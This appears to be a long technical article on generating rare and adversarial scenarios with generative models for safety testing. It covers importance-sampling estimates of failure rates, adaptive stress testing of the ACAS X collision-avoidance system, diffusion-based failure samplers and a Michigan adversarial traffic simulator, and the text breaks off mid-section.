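# Using controllable generative models to produce rare and adversarial behaviour for safety testing

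## Why rare failures must be generated, and what generating them changes

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new examples of the kind of data it learned from, such as street traffic, X-ray images or conversations. It is controllable if a user can direct it towards examples with a chosen property. Engineers have started to use such models in safety testing. For example, they have a model produce several thousand versions of a scene in which a child runs out from behind a parked van, and run a driverless car's software through each one in simulation, rather than wait for a car to meet the scene on the road. Testers of robots, medical image classifiers and language models do much the same with other kinds of data. The system under test is the driving software, robot policy, classifier or language model whose safety they examine.

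Systems such as self-driving cars fail too rarely for ordinary testing to reveal much about how they fail, so it is very useful to be able to generate dangerous situations on demand. But these situations are far more common in generated tests than on real roads, so the crash rate in testing is not the real crash rate. A car that crashes in a third of the generated scenes may crash in one real journey in ten million, or in none. Estimating the real rate from the test rate is a statistical problem much older than generative models, and sometimes it has no solution.

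### How far a car would have to drive

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles driverless cars would need to cover before anyone could judge their safety from the road alone. Their benchmark was the human driver in the United States, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If its true death rate per mile is F, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than F, the fleet has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

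n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

For the human death rate, this comes to 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

That case requires the fewest miles because it assumes a perfect record. If a fleet does have fatal crashes, estimating its death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. This number doesn't depend on how rare deaths are, but the distance needed to accumulate them does. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. The table gives the distances that Kalra and Paddock calculated, all at 95% confidence.

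| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

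The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the improvement over human drivers were 5% instead of 20%, they would have to drive 215 billion miles. The benchmark also changes over time; the American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

Ten years later, the right-hand side of that table is no longer hypothetical. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million of the company's miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for humans. Anyone with a large fleet can now measure common crashes by counting them. But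 Waymo does not report deaths separately, because the mileage is still too small for a statistically significant comparison.

The same figures combine miles from many versions of the software, because each version alone has too few. More driving will not solve this for a developer who wants to know whether next month's version is safe, because that version has no road miles yet.

Regulators and standards bodies use the same calculation. ISO 21448, the international standard for driving hazards that arise without a component failure, sets the test distance at −ln(α) / A, where A is the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted risk of passing an unsafe system. With α at 5%, this is again about three divided by the rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that the distance justifies the claim only if the driving sufficiently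 covers the hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. For example, a hundred million miles of motorway driving are poor evidence of how safely a car drives on school streets. If the car behaves hazardously during the test, the developer may have to modify it and start a new test, because extending the old one would raise the risk of passing an unsafe system above α.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods alongside driving, such as accelerated testing and simulation. They expected uncertainty to remain even with these methods.

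### Any failure, a likely failure, or a failure rate

How a tester should use a simulator depends on what the tester wants to know. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three aims. A "black box" is a system that testers can run but whose internals are unknown or too complex to reason about, as is true of most systems built on large neural networks.

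A situation, x, is everything in the surroundings that the tester can vary, such as the movements of each pedestrian and vehicle over ten seconds. The deployment distribution, p(x), describes how often each situation arises in real use. Testers build p(x) from expert judgement or fit it to recorded data. They also need a definition of failure that a computer can check, such as the car touching a pedestrian.

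Falsification is the search for any scenario x in which the system fails, regardless of how likely x is under the deployment distribution. One counterexample proves that the failure exists, which is often enough for an engineer who wants to repair the software. Random search would find few counterexamples, so testers usually use an optimiser to minimise a score, such as the smallest distance between the car and anyone else. The optimiser can produce absurd scenarios, such as three pedestrians sprinting into the road from different sides at the same instant.

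Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that make the system fail. This favours failures the system might plausibly meet, so it is a sensible guide to what to repair first. However, it does not produce a failure rate. A kind of failure that can happen in a thousand slightly different ways may be much more common overall than the single most likely failure, even though each variant is less likely.

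Failure probability estimation aims to find how likely the system is to fail in a situation drawn from p(x). An authority needs this probability, P, to decide whether to accept a system. A search can find a thousand collisions, each of which is enough for falsification, and still provide no estimate of P.

### Generators and how testers direct them

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies on using generative models to produce test scenarios. Before such models, experts wrote them by hand, engineers extracted them from recorded driving, or search algorithms explored a space of adjustable parameters. A generative model instead learns patterns from examples and produces new examples that resemble the originals without copying them. Language models do this with text, and much of the work on traffic, images and video uses diffusion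 models.

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. Its training data might include a ten-second recording of traffic, stored as a long list of positions. During training, engineers gradually add random noise to the positions until nothing of the recording remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise in each noisy version. To generate a new scene, a program starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network's predictions to subtract some of it. The result is a traffic scene that never took place, with cars that keep to lanes and slow down for one another because the cars in the recordings did.

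By default, such a model mostly produces ordinary traffic. The usual way to request a particular kind of situation is conditioning. Engineers train the model on examples paired with extra information, such as a street map, the cars' starting positions or a sentence of description. The user then supplies that kind of information and receives matching examples. The model draws from p(x | c), the distribution of situations x given the condition c, instead of from p(x). Another method, guidance, changes each step of a diffusion model's sampling so that the result scores higher on a chosen objective. A steered sample is a situation produced by a generator that has been pushed towards some property, whatever the method.

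Controllability is how reliably a generator produces the situation its user asks for. If a tester asks for a cyclist running a red light and a fifth of the scenes have no cyclist, the tester can discard those scenes. It is worse if the cyclist always comes from the right, because discarding scenes won't produce cyclists from other directions.

Realism is how closely generated situations resemble real ones, both individually and in their proportions. Each scene may be realistic, with believable speeds and no cars passing through walls, while the collection has too many lorries or too little rain. Somebody looking at samples one at a time can judge whether each scene is realistic but can hardly detect wrong proportions, which are what matter for failure rates. The simulator must also be faithful, since it determines whether a given x counts as a failure. According to Song and colleagues, European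 Union rules on the approval of automated vehicles require manufacturers to validate any simulation tools they use.

Weak generalisation to data under-represented in the training set is a recurring limitation across the 91 studies. This is a problem for safety testing because recordings of normal operation rarely contain dangerous situations. A model trained on a million hours of traffic with only four near-collisions has little basis for generating a new kind. It can still recombine ordinary events. For example, a lane change, a gap between vehicles and a moment of late braking, each ordinary on its own, may together cause a crash that nobody recorded.

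Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of situation, or of failure, that a set of tests reaches. Corso and colleagues describe several ways to measure it. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the space of possible situations that contains no test, so a small value means that no large region is untested. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between any region's share of the tests and its share of the total volume. Both measures weight regions by volume, so a region of situations that never occur counts as much as an equally large region of common ones, and dispersion is hard to compute when x has many dimensions. Testers can also stop when further tests add little new coverage, but this also happens when a generator starts repeating itself. There is no good measure of failure coverage, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a system can fail.

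### Turning steered samples back into a rate

Importance sampling, which physicists were using by the late 1940s, is the standard method for estimating a rare event's probability from samples in which the event is common. The tester draws situations from a proposal distribution q(x), under which failures happen more often than under p(x), and then corrects for the exaggeration. Each sample receives an importance weight:

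w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

A situation that q produces a thousand times as often as deployment would has a weight of one thousandth. The estimate of the failure probability from N samples is the average

P̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) × fail(xᵢ)

where fail(xᵢ) equals 1 if the system fails in situation xᵢ and 0 if it does not. The reason it works takes one line. On average, a failing situation x turns up with frequency q(x) and adds p(x)/q(x) each time, so its expected contribution is p(x), exactly what it would have contributed under plain sampling. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, provided that q(x) is greater than zero wherever p(x) is greater than zero and the system fails. Elsewhere q may be zero without harm. If a situation cannot lead to failure, leaving it out costs nothing.

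Suppose the true failure probability P is one in a million. With plain sampling over N runs, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by P) is about 1/√(N × P). A relative error of 10% therefore requires N × P = 100, which means about 100 failures in 100 million runs. At one second per run, that takes a little over three years on one machine.

Now suppose q makes failure 10% likely and every failing situation has the same weight, 0.00001. The average is correct, because 0.1 × 0.00001 is one in a million. The relative error is now √(0.9 / (0.1 × N)), which equals 10% at N = 900. The tester sees about 90 failures in fifteen minutes, nearly as many as before.

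The best possible q is the failure distribution, which is p(x) restricted to the situations in which the system fails and rescaled so that it adds up to one. Every sample from it is a failure with weight exactly P, so a single run gives P with no error. But writing this distribution down requires knowing P and every failing situation. Corso and colleagues explain that practical algorithms try to approximate it from the failures they have already found.

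Conditioning allows a simpler version of the same correction. Suppose pedestrians step out from behind parked vans on one journey in 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 2% of generated scenes of this type. Such scenes then contribute 0.02 × 0.00001, or one in five million journeys, to the failure probability. The tester doesn't need a weight for each scene, but does need the one-in-100,000 figure, which has to come from counting real journeys. The accuracy of the 2% depends on how closely the generator's mixture of speeds, distances and pedestrians matches reality. This simpler version matters because many generators produce samples without providing q(x), which is needed to calculate individual weights.

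### Two errors that more samples do not repair

In the 900-run example, the tester knows p(x) exactly and q reaches every failure. Neither holds automatically.

Suppose first that p is wrong. All the failures involve a hard cut-in, in which another driver swerves into the lane just ahead, and real drivers do this ten times as often as the tester's p(x) implies. Every weight is then ten times too small, so the 900 runs produce an estimate of one in a million, with a relative error of 10%, when the true figure is one in 100,000. If cut-ins accounted for only half of the estimated failure probability, the true figure would be 5.5 in a million, still far outside the error bars. Errors this large are plausible, because the manoeuvres that cause failures are often rare themselves and the recordings used to estimate p(x) may contain only a handful of each.

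The other error is in q. Suppose p(x) is now correct, and half the failures are cut-ins while the other half involve pedestrians on unlit roads. The generator produces many cut-ins but never a pedestrian on an unlit road. This violates the condition for an unbiased estimate, and the result converges to 0.5 in a million, half the true value. More runs reduce the relative error the tester reports, from 10% at 900 runs to 1% at 90,000, but they don't correct the bias.

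Giving the unlit pedestrian a small place in q satisfies the condition and makes the estimate unbiased, but the estimate can still be unreliable. Suppose the generator produces that failure once in 100,000 runs. Each such failure then carries a weight of 0.05, ten thousand times that of a cut-in. If 100 testers each perform 900 runs, we can expect about 99 of them never to see one and to report roughly 0.5 in a million, as before. The remaining tester will see one and report about 56 in a million. The estimates are correct on average, but each one is wrong. More samples do help here, but a relative error of 10% would take about 2.5 million runs rather than 900. In *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures, the Stanford statistician Owen (2018) says that importance sampling done well can make an intractable problem easy, but that it can also give infinite variance.

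Very large weights are a warning sign of a badly chosen q, as is a small effective sample size, the number of plain samples that would give the same precision. Some of the methods that Corso and colleagues survey adjust the proposal so that no weight exceeds a limit, or combine the weighted estimate with a plain one to limit the error from a bad q. These checks work only if the tester has drawn some of the samples that q makes too rare. If a tester's 90 failures are all cut-ins, all 90 weights are identical and nothing looks wrong. Checking that the weights average about 1 over all runs does not help either, because the missing pedestrian cases shift that average by less than a millionth. Only evidence from outside q can expose the gap, such as recorded accidents, a different generator, or a long stretch of plain simulation.

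### What to ask of a steered test

There is a strong case for steering when the aim is to find failures. It can produce situations that no test fleet has met, at a small fraction of the cost of waiting for them and without endangering anyone. Engineers can also run a new version of the software through the same ten thousand scenes overnight, whereas road miles test only the version that drove them. The weights hardly matter for this purpose, because if the car hits someone in a physically possible scene, the engineers have a fault to repair however often that scene occurs.

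A raw failure rate on steered samples mainly reflects how hard the tester pushed the generator. Two testers could report 5% and 50% for the same car because they used different settings. Estimating how often the system will fail in deployment therefore requires weights that correct for the steering. Even then, the estimate may be wrong if the deployment distribution is wrong, the proposal leaves out whole kinds of failure, or the simulator misjudges what counts as a crash.

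Two questions therefore apply to any test of this kind, whether of an aircraft's collision-avoidance logic or a chatbot. The first is whether steering finds failures that ordinary testing would miss, with fewer resources and without endangering people. The second is whether anyone can convert the results into estimates of how often failures occur in deployment, which requires a defensible p(x), a q that reaches the failures that matter, and some comparison with real-world outcomes.

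## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the likeliest failures

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft may come too close. These instructions, known as resolution advisories, usually come 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. In the 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing ACAS X to succeed TCAS. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) tested prototypes of ACAS X by searching for ways in which aircraft could still nearly collide.

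A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which aviation calls a near mid-air collision. In almost six million simulated encounters, the probability of a failure was 1.7 in 10,000 with a late prototype of ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS. The developers also wanted to know what the remaining failures looked like, but random simulation is a slow way to collect them.

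### How adaptive stress testing works

The simulator runs in one-second steps for up to 50 seconds. At each step it draws random inputs, called disturbances, which together make up the situation x. In the ACAS X study, the disturbances were the pilots' own choices of speed, turn and climb. The probability of each choice came from a model that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar recordings of American airspace. Everything else followed fixed rules. The sensors had no noise, and every pilot obeyed every advisory after a delay of five seconds, or three seconds for later advisories in the same encounter.

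The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software with its internal state hidden, so a search algorithm could not read or set it. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the rest of the simulator was also too complicated to control piece by piece. Lee and colleagues therefore controlled the simulator through its random number generator. A starting value, the seed, determines the numbers the generator produces, so the same sequence of seeds always produces the same run. Each second, the search algorithm picks a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw the pilots' next movements. The simulator then returns the likelihood of those movements, whether a near collision has occurred, and the miss distance. To try something else from an earlier moment, the algorithm restarts the simulator and replays the seeds up to that point.

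Each complete run receives a score:

score = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) + (R if the run ends in a near collision, −d if it does not)

Here xₜ and sₜ are the disturbance and the state of the simulation at second t, R is a fixed bonus, and d is the closest the aircraft came to each other. The distance term guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss by 600 feet scores better than a miss by 3,000. R has to be large enough for any failure to outscore any miss. Once the algorithm has found a failure, only the likelihood term can improve the score, so it then searches for more probable failures.

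The likelihood term matters because sufficiently extreme disturbances can almost always cause a failure. For example, a pilot can dive at another aircraft at the last moment, and no advisory will help. Suppose that each second a pilot carries on as before with probability 0.9 or makes one particular abrupt manoeuvre with probability 0.001. A 40-second encounter that ends in a collision after one abrupt manoeuvre scores −11.0 on the likelihood term, and one that takes three scores −24.6. These scores are sums of log probabilities, so the first collision is 810,000 times as likely as the second. Without the term, both would score the same, and the search might return either.

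The search method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to increase a reward. This particular one, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree whose branches are seeds. At each point in the tree it either tries a new seed or follows the existing one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average score of runs that took that seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the algorithm chose that seed there, and c is a constant. The square root favours seeds with few trials. There are so many possible seeds that the algorithm might never try one twice, so Lee and colleagues capped the number at each point at 0.5 × N^0.85, which is about 25 seeds after 100 visits. When a run leaves the part of the tree built so far, random seeds complete it, which amounts to letting the pilots fly normally. The algorithm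 returns the best run it has seen.

### What the searches found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues also built a comparative version, which runs two simulators on the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS. Its score rewards a near collision in one and a safe distance in the other. Developers can use the same setup to check whether a software update has introduced new faults.

| Search | Starting encounters | Search iterations for each | Near collisions found |
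|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 28 runs, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 3,000 | 39 runs, from 22 encounters |

Random simulation, given the same computing time on the same laptop, found no near collisions in the two-aircraft encounters, which is good evidence that the search finds failures with less computing time. However, the 18% is not a failure rate; it is about a thousand times the failure probability that ordinary simulation gave for a later prototype. When a search found nothing, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the encounter was safe or the algorithm had missed something.

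Several of the two-aircraft failures resulted from timing. In one, ACAS X advised an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. The aircraft was then below the other one and climbed towards it. ACAS X reversed the advisory too late. Most failures combined several such causes, including a turn that shortened the time available and a change of vertical speed just before the advisory.

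The three-aircraft searches also exposed a flaw in the logic. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each sends the other a message saying which direction to avoid. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In the failures, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

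ACAS X issues advisories later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. In one encounter from the comparison, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second, and the advisories came too late to stop them from crossing. The reverse search found more failures, 39 against 28, which is consistent with the result from ordinary simulation that ACAS X is safer. The ratio of these counts isn't a ratio of risks, because both counts depend on how well the search happened to work.

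Estimates of how pilots are likely to behave could also affect the design of ACAS X. In some failures, a pilot flying level suddenly accelerated towards a passing aircraft. ACAS X could warn earlier to guard against this, but it would then issue more alerts on ordinary flights. Lee and colleagues considered these manoeuvres extremely rare, and rarer in reality than their model implied, because the simulator left out the preliminary traffic alerts that make pilots more careful.

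The method is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the same arrangement of simulator, adversary and reward for testing ships' systems.

### Sampling all the failures instead of the likeliest

Once a search for the most likely failure has found a good example of one kind, nothing directs it to look for another. For example, a controller that balances a pole may let it fall left or right. If falling left is slightly more likely, the search settles on failures to the left, and the engineer learns nothing about failures to the right.

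*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents DiFS, a method for sampling from the whole failure distribution. DiFS trains a diffusion model to generate complete sequences of disturbances. The model takes one input, a target robustness, which sets how close the run should come to failure. For a lunar lander, robustness is the distance between the landing point and the edge of the pad.

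Failures are too rare to supply training data at the start, so DiFS approaches them in stages:

1. Draw 10,000 disturbance sequences from the assumed distribution p(x), simulate them, and record the robustness of each run.
2. Set a threshold that the worst half of the runs fall below (the worst 30% for the hardest problem), and train the diffusion model on recorded runs.
3. Ask the model for new sequences, with requested robustness values spread evenly between the current threshold and failure.
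4. Simulate the new sequences, record how close they really came, and set a lower threshold from the worst of them.
5. Add the new runs to the collection, retrain on those below the previous threshold, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

In step 3, the tester spreads requests evenly as a compromise. Asking only for failures would leave the early model with almost no examples to learn from, and asking only for runs near the current threshold would slow progress. Telling the model each run's robustness also helps. On the simplest test problem, DiFS needed about four rounds with this information and eight without it.

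Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems. A problem's dimension is the number of values in a disturbance sequence, so six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps give a dimension of 1,200.

| Problem | What the disturbances change | Dimension | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | Two random numbers | 2 | The pair lands in one of two far corners |
| Inverted pendulum | Torque on the pendulum | 100 | It leans more than 30 degrees |
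| Road intersection | Perceived position and speed of the other car | 96 | The cars almost touch |
| Lunar lander | Perceived position and tilt | 400 | It lands off the pad |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Perceived orientation and rotation | 1,200 | The aircraft hits the ground |

For each problem, the study compared 1,000 samples from each method with 1,000 genuine failures collected by plain random simulation. Coverage is the share of genuine failures that have at least one generated sample no further away than their fifth-nearest genuine failure. Density measures how closely the samples concentrate where the genuine failures are. The study also recorded the share of samples that made the system fail.

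The baselines were adaptive stress testing and a cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution (here a mixture of two bell curves) to the worst runs so far. The averages over five repetitions on the two largest problems were as follows.

| | DiFS | Cross-entropy | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, coverage | 0.88 | No failures found | 0.03 |
| Lunar lander, samples that fail | 67% | 0% | 91% |
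| F-16, coverage | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.002 |
| F-16, samples that fail | 69% | 42% | 41% |

Adaptive stress testing produced more failures than DiFS on the lander, but they were nearly all alike. It was designed to return one likely failure, so its low coverage is expected and isn't a defect for that purpose. The F-16 result is more surprising because DiFS also produced more failures per sample there.

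The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so collecting 1,000 genuine failures took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. DiFS used 100,000 simulations, but without the genuine failures nobody would know that it had reached most of the failures. If the lander failed once in a billion runs, the same check would take about 700 years on that core. DiFS also uses p(x) only for the first 10,000 runs and never reweights the later ones, so the algorithm itself cannot correct a model that gradually comes to favour some failures over others.

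*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (July 2025) applied the same framework to a car at a four-way intersection, so that a planner could account for likely failures, and ran into a version of this problem. Collisions with cars arriving from the north were much more frequent than others and soon dominated the training data, and the model overlooked failures involving cars from the other directions. A faithful sample of the failure distribution should contain more of the common failures but still include some of the others.

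### From failures to a probability

DiFS shows what failures look like without estimating how often they occur. In December 2024 Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, combined a learned generator with importance sampling, which weights each sample by p(x)/q(x). Their method, SPAIS, chooses disturbances one step at a time. A small neural network looks at the current state of the simulation and outputs a bell curve from which to draw the next disturbance. It can therefore learn to push a pendulum left when it is already leaning left. The simulator's own behaviour appears in both p and q and cancels, so the weight of a run is a product over its time steps:

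w = Π p(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

The ideal proposal is the failure distribution, but training the network to imitate it requires samples of failures that the tester does not yet have. SPAIS therefore starts with a set of runs and improves it gradually. In each round, the network generates new runs, and a new run replaces an old one with probability min(1, w′/w), where w′ and w are the weights of the new and old runs multiplied by a score for how close each came to failure. The score rises smoothly, so the network can still learn from runs that narrowly avoid failure. The network then trains on the updated set. Its training objective, the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, becomes very large if q assigns almost no probability to a failure that p allows, which encourages the network to cover every kind of failure.

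Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with plain sampling, a cross-entropy method and PG-AIS, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. Each estimate used 50,000 simulated runs. The errors below are averaged over ten trials and given as a percentage of a reference value from ten million plain runs.

| System | Reference failure probability | SPAIS | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS |
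|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 in 100,000 | 6% | 81% | 53% | 47% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 in 100,000 | 9% | 28% | 22% | 41% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 in 100,000 | 18% | 54% | 26% | 91% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 in 100,000 | 9% | 74% | 113% | 94% |

SPAIS had the smallest error on all four. The reference values are uncertain, because ten million runs of the pendulum contain only about 196 failures, which gives a relative error of 7%. This comparison therefore could not detect an error much smaller than 6%.

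The cross-entropy result for the pendulum is a real example of a proposal that misses a whole kind of failure. The method only pushed the pendulum one way, so it found only one of the two kinds of fall. Its estimates were on average 54% too low, but they varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so a tester who saw just those ten estimates would have thought them very reliable.

SPAIS needs a q that is simple enough to calculate, and a bell curve at each step meets that need. Diffusion models can represent more complicated failures, but they don't readily provide the weights. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and Williams, 2026) presents a method that guides a population of samples towards the rare event while keeping a weight for each, so it produces both examples and a probability. On a diffusion model of the climate,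 it accurately estimated probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, and was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain sampling. These are probabilities under the diffusion model, which may differ from those of the real climate.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that steering only part of the situation can also greatly reduce the number of runs needed to find a failure. Suppose the system fails only under certain conditions, such as a sharp turn by the other aircraft. If these conditions arise with probability δ and the system then fails with probability ε, each run of plain sampling finds a failure with probability δ × ε. If the tester raises the probability of the conditions to q, and the generator produces everything else as it would really follow from them, the chance of finding a failure becomes q × ε. With δ at one in 1,000 and ε at 1%,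 plain sampling takes an average of 100,000 runs to find the first failure. If half the runs contain a sharp turn, the average falls to 200. The proof assumes that the generator exactly reproduces everything that follows from the turn.

Other work addresses how confident we can be in an estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) concerns sets of starting states from which a system should remain safe. It points to Hoeffding's and Bennett's inequalities, which give a limit on how far an average of bounded values is likely to be from the true mean. They apply to weighted samples and a finite number of runs, and do not assume a particular shape for the distribution.

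*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines sampling with proof for ordinary software. A tester who relies on sampling alone needs about three billion runs without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion runs. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by probability, the tester needs only three million runs, all on inputs the proof doesn't cover. But this calculation assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input arises in use, and the paper leaves uncertainty about that to future work.

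### When the disturbance model is wrong

All these methods calculate a failure's likelihood from a disturbance model, and the models in the experiments are often very simple. For the lunar lander, each error in perceived position and tilt was drawn from a bell curve, independently of the previous error. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise assumed bell-curve sensor noise for a car at an intersection. Delecki and colleagues found two groups of lander failures, each resembling a constant error that made the lander drift to one side. If 200 errors are independent, the chance that they average at least half a standard deviation in a given direction is less than one in a trillion. A badly calibrated sensor would have such an error on every flight. DiFS found the right kind of failure, but the assumed model would greatly underestimate how often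 it happens to a real lander with a faulty sensor.

The most doubtful assumption in the ACAS X study was that pilots always obey. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2018) examined pilots' responses in 80,955 encounters recorded by American radars. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the advisories required 1,500. Even by this lenient measure, pilots complied with only 56% of instructions to climb or descend, obeying 77% of those to descend but 44% of those to climb. They were especially unlikely to comply when they had to reverse a climb or descent. Ignoring an advisory isn't necessarily dangerous, since the pilots may see the other aircraft.

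Londner and Moss then simulated almost four million encounters, weighted by how often each would occur, to see how much the pilot model affected estimated collision risk. In one version, every pilot had a 66% chance of complying. In the other, the chance varied by encounter but still averaged 66%. The estimated risk was 21% higher in the second version when both aircraft carried TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did. Pilots tended to comply less in the encounters where complying would have helped most, and the constant probability didn't account for this. The estimates apply behaviour from mostly routine encounters to dangerous ones, but pilots might respond differently if they saw a collision coming.

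An error of 21% is small beside the tenfold errors possible when a model misjudges a rare manoeuvre, but both versions had the correct average. The ACAS X study assumed 100% compliance, so the probability of a pilot ignoring an advisory altogether was zero, and no search could find the failures that would result. Pilots could manoeuvre against an advisory only during the delay before they obeyed it. Some of the failures involved such manoeuvres, and Lee and colleagues judged those failures to be very rare in actual operation.

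European radar data casts doubt on that judgement. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), a report by the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, found that pilots often did not fly advisories correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, reports that in twelve months of EUROCONTROL's data, pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. However, ACAS X coped with most simulated pilots who began by disobeying, and usually failed only if they manoeuvred very aggressively. The European percentages don't show how many real pilots manoeuvred that aggressively. According to FlightGlobal, EUROCONTROL said it was "not well placed" to determine directly whether the incorrect responses had reduced safety.

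A tester who treats compliance as a disturbance, rather than a fixed rule, can correct some of these errors without running new simulations. Importance weights depend on p(x) only through the numerator, so the tester can recalculate them for the saved runs when better data arrives. This works only if the saved runs include enough of the behaviour that turned out to be more common.

The search cannot find failures in situations that the simulator cannot represent. On 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the airliner's TCAS had worked as designed. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains that TCAS does not issue resolution advisories below certain altitudes, so the crew never received one. The helicopter had no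 integrated traffic alerting system, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, which also reports the investigators' view that newer systems, including the airliner version of ACAS X, could have significantly reduced the risk. The NTSB's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) likewise found that this version's alerts improved on those of TCAS. But the 2018 searches could not have produced this encounter, because every aircraft in them carried a working collision avoidance system.

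## The University of Michigan's test traffic: crash rates from adversarial drivers

A driverless car on a motorway may meet hundreds of other vehicles in an hour, so its simulator needs a model of how their drivers behave. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, built such a model at the University of Michigan from recordings of real traffic. The surrounding vehicles, called background vehicles, drive as people in the recordings did, except at a few critical moments, when the simulator makes one of them much more likely to do something dangerous. The simulator records the importance weight of each change, so the test produces an estimated crash rate as well as a collection of crashes.

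### Learning ordinary traffic

The recordings came from two Michigan research programmes in which instrumented cars logged their own position and speed, and those of nearby vehicles, ten times a second. Feng and colleagues kept only the recordings of daylight motorway driving on dry roads, which left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes. They sorted the data into six kinds of situation, such as following another car or cutting in ahead of one.

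Each simulated driver has 33 options: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, or choose one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. For each combination of speeds and distances, the researchers counted how often real drivers chose each option. Every simulated second, the simulator picks each background vehicle's next manoeuvre at random, using the frequencies for its current situation as probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen manoeuvres over a whole run gives the run's probability under the deployment distribution, p(x).

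Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of this traffic and found that the speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the recordings. The models that traffic engineers normally use produced much less natural patterns. These models are also a poor basis for counting crashes, because their designers built them to avoid collisions.

### Choosing when a driver becomes dangerous

Each second, the simulator scores every manoeuvre open to every vehicle near the car under test:

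criticality = (probability that a real driver makes the manoeuvre) × (probability that it leads to a crash with the car)

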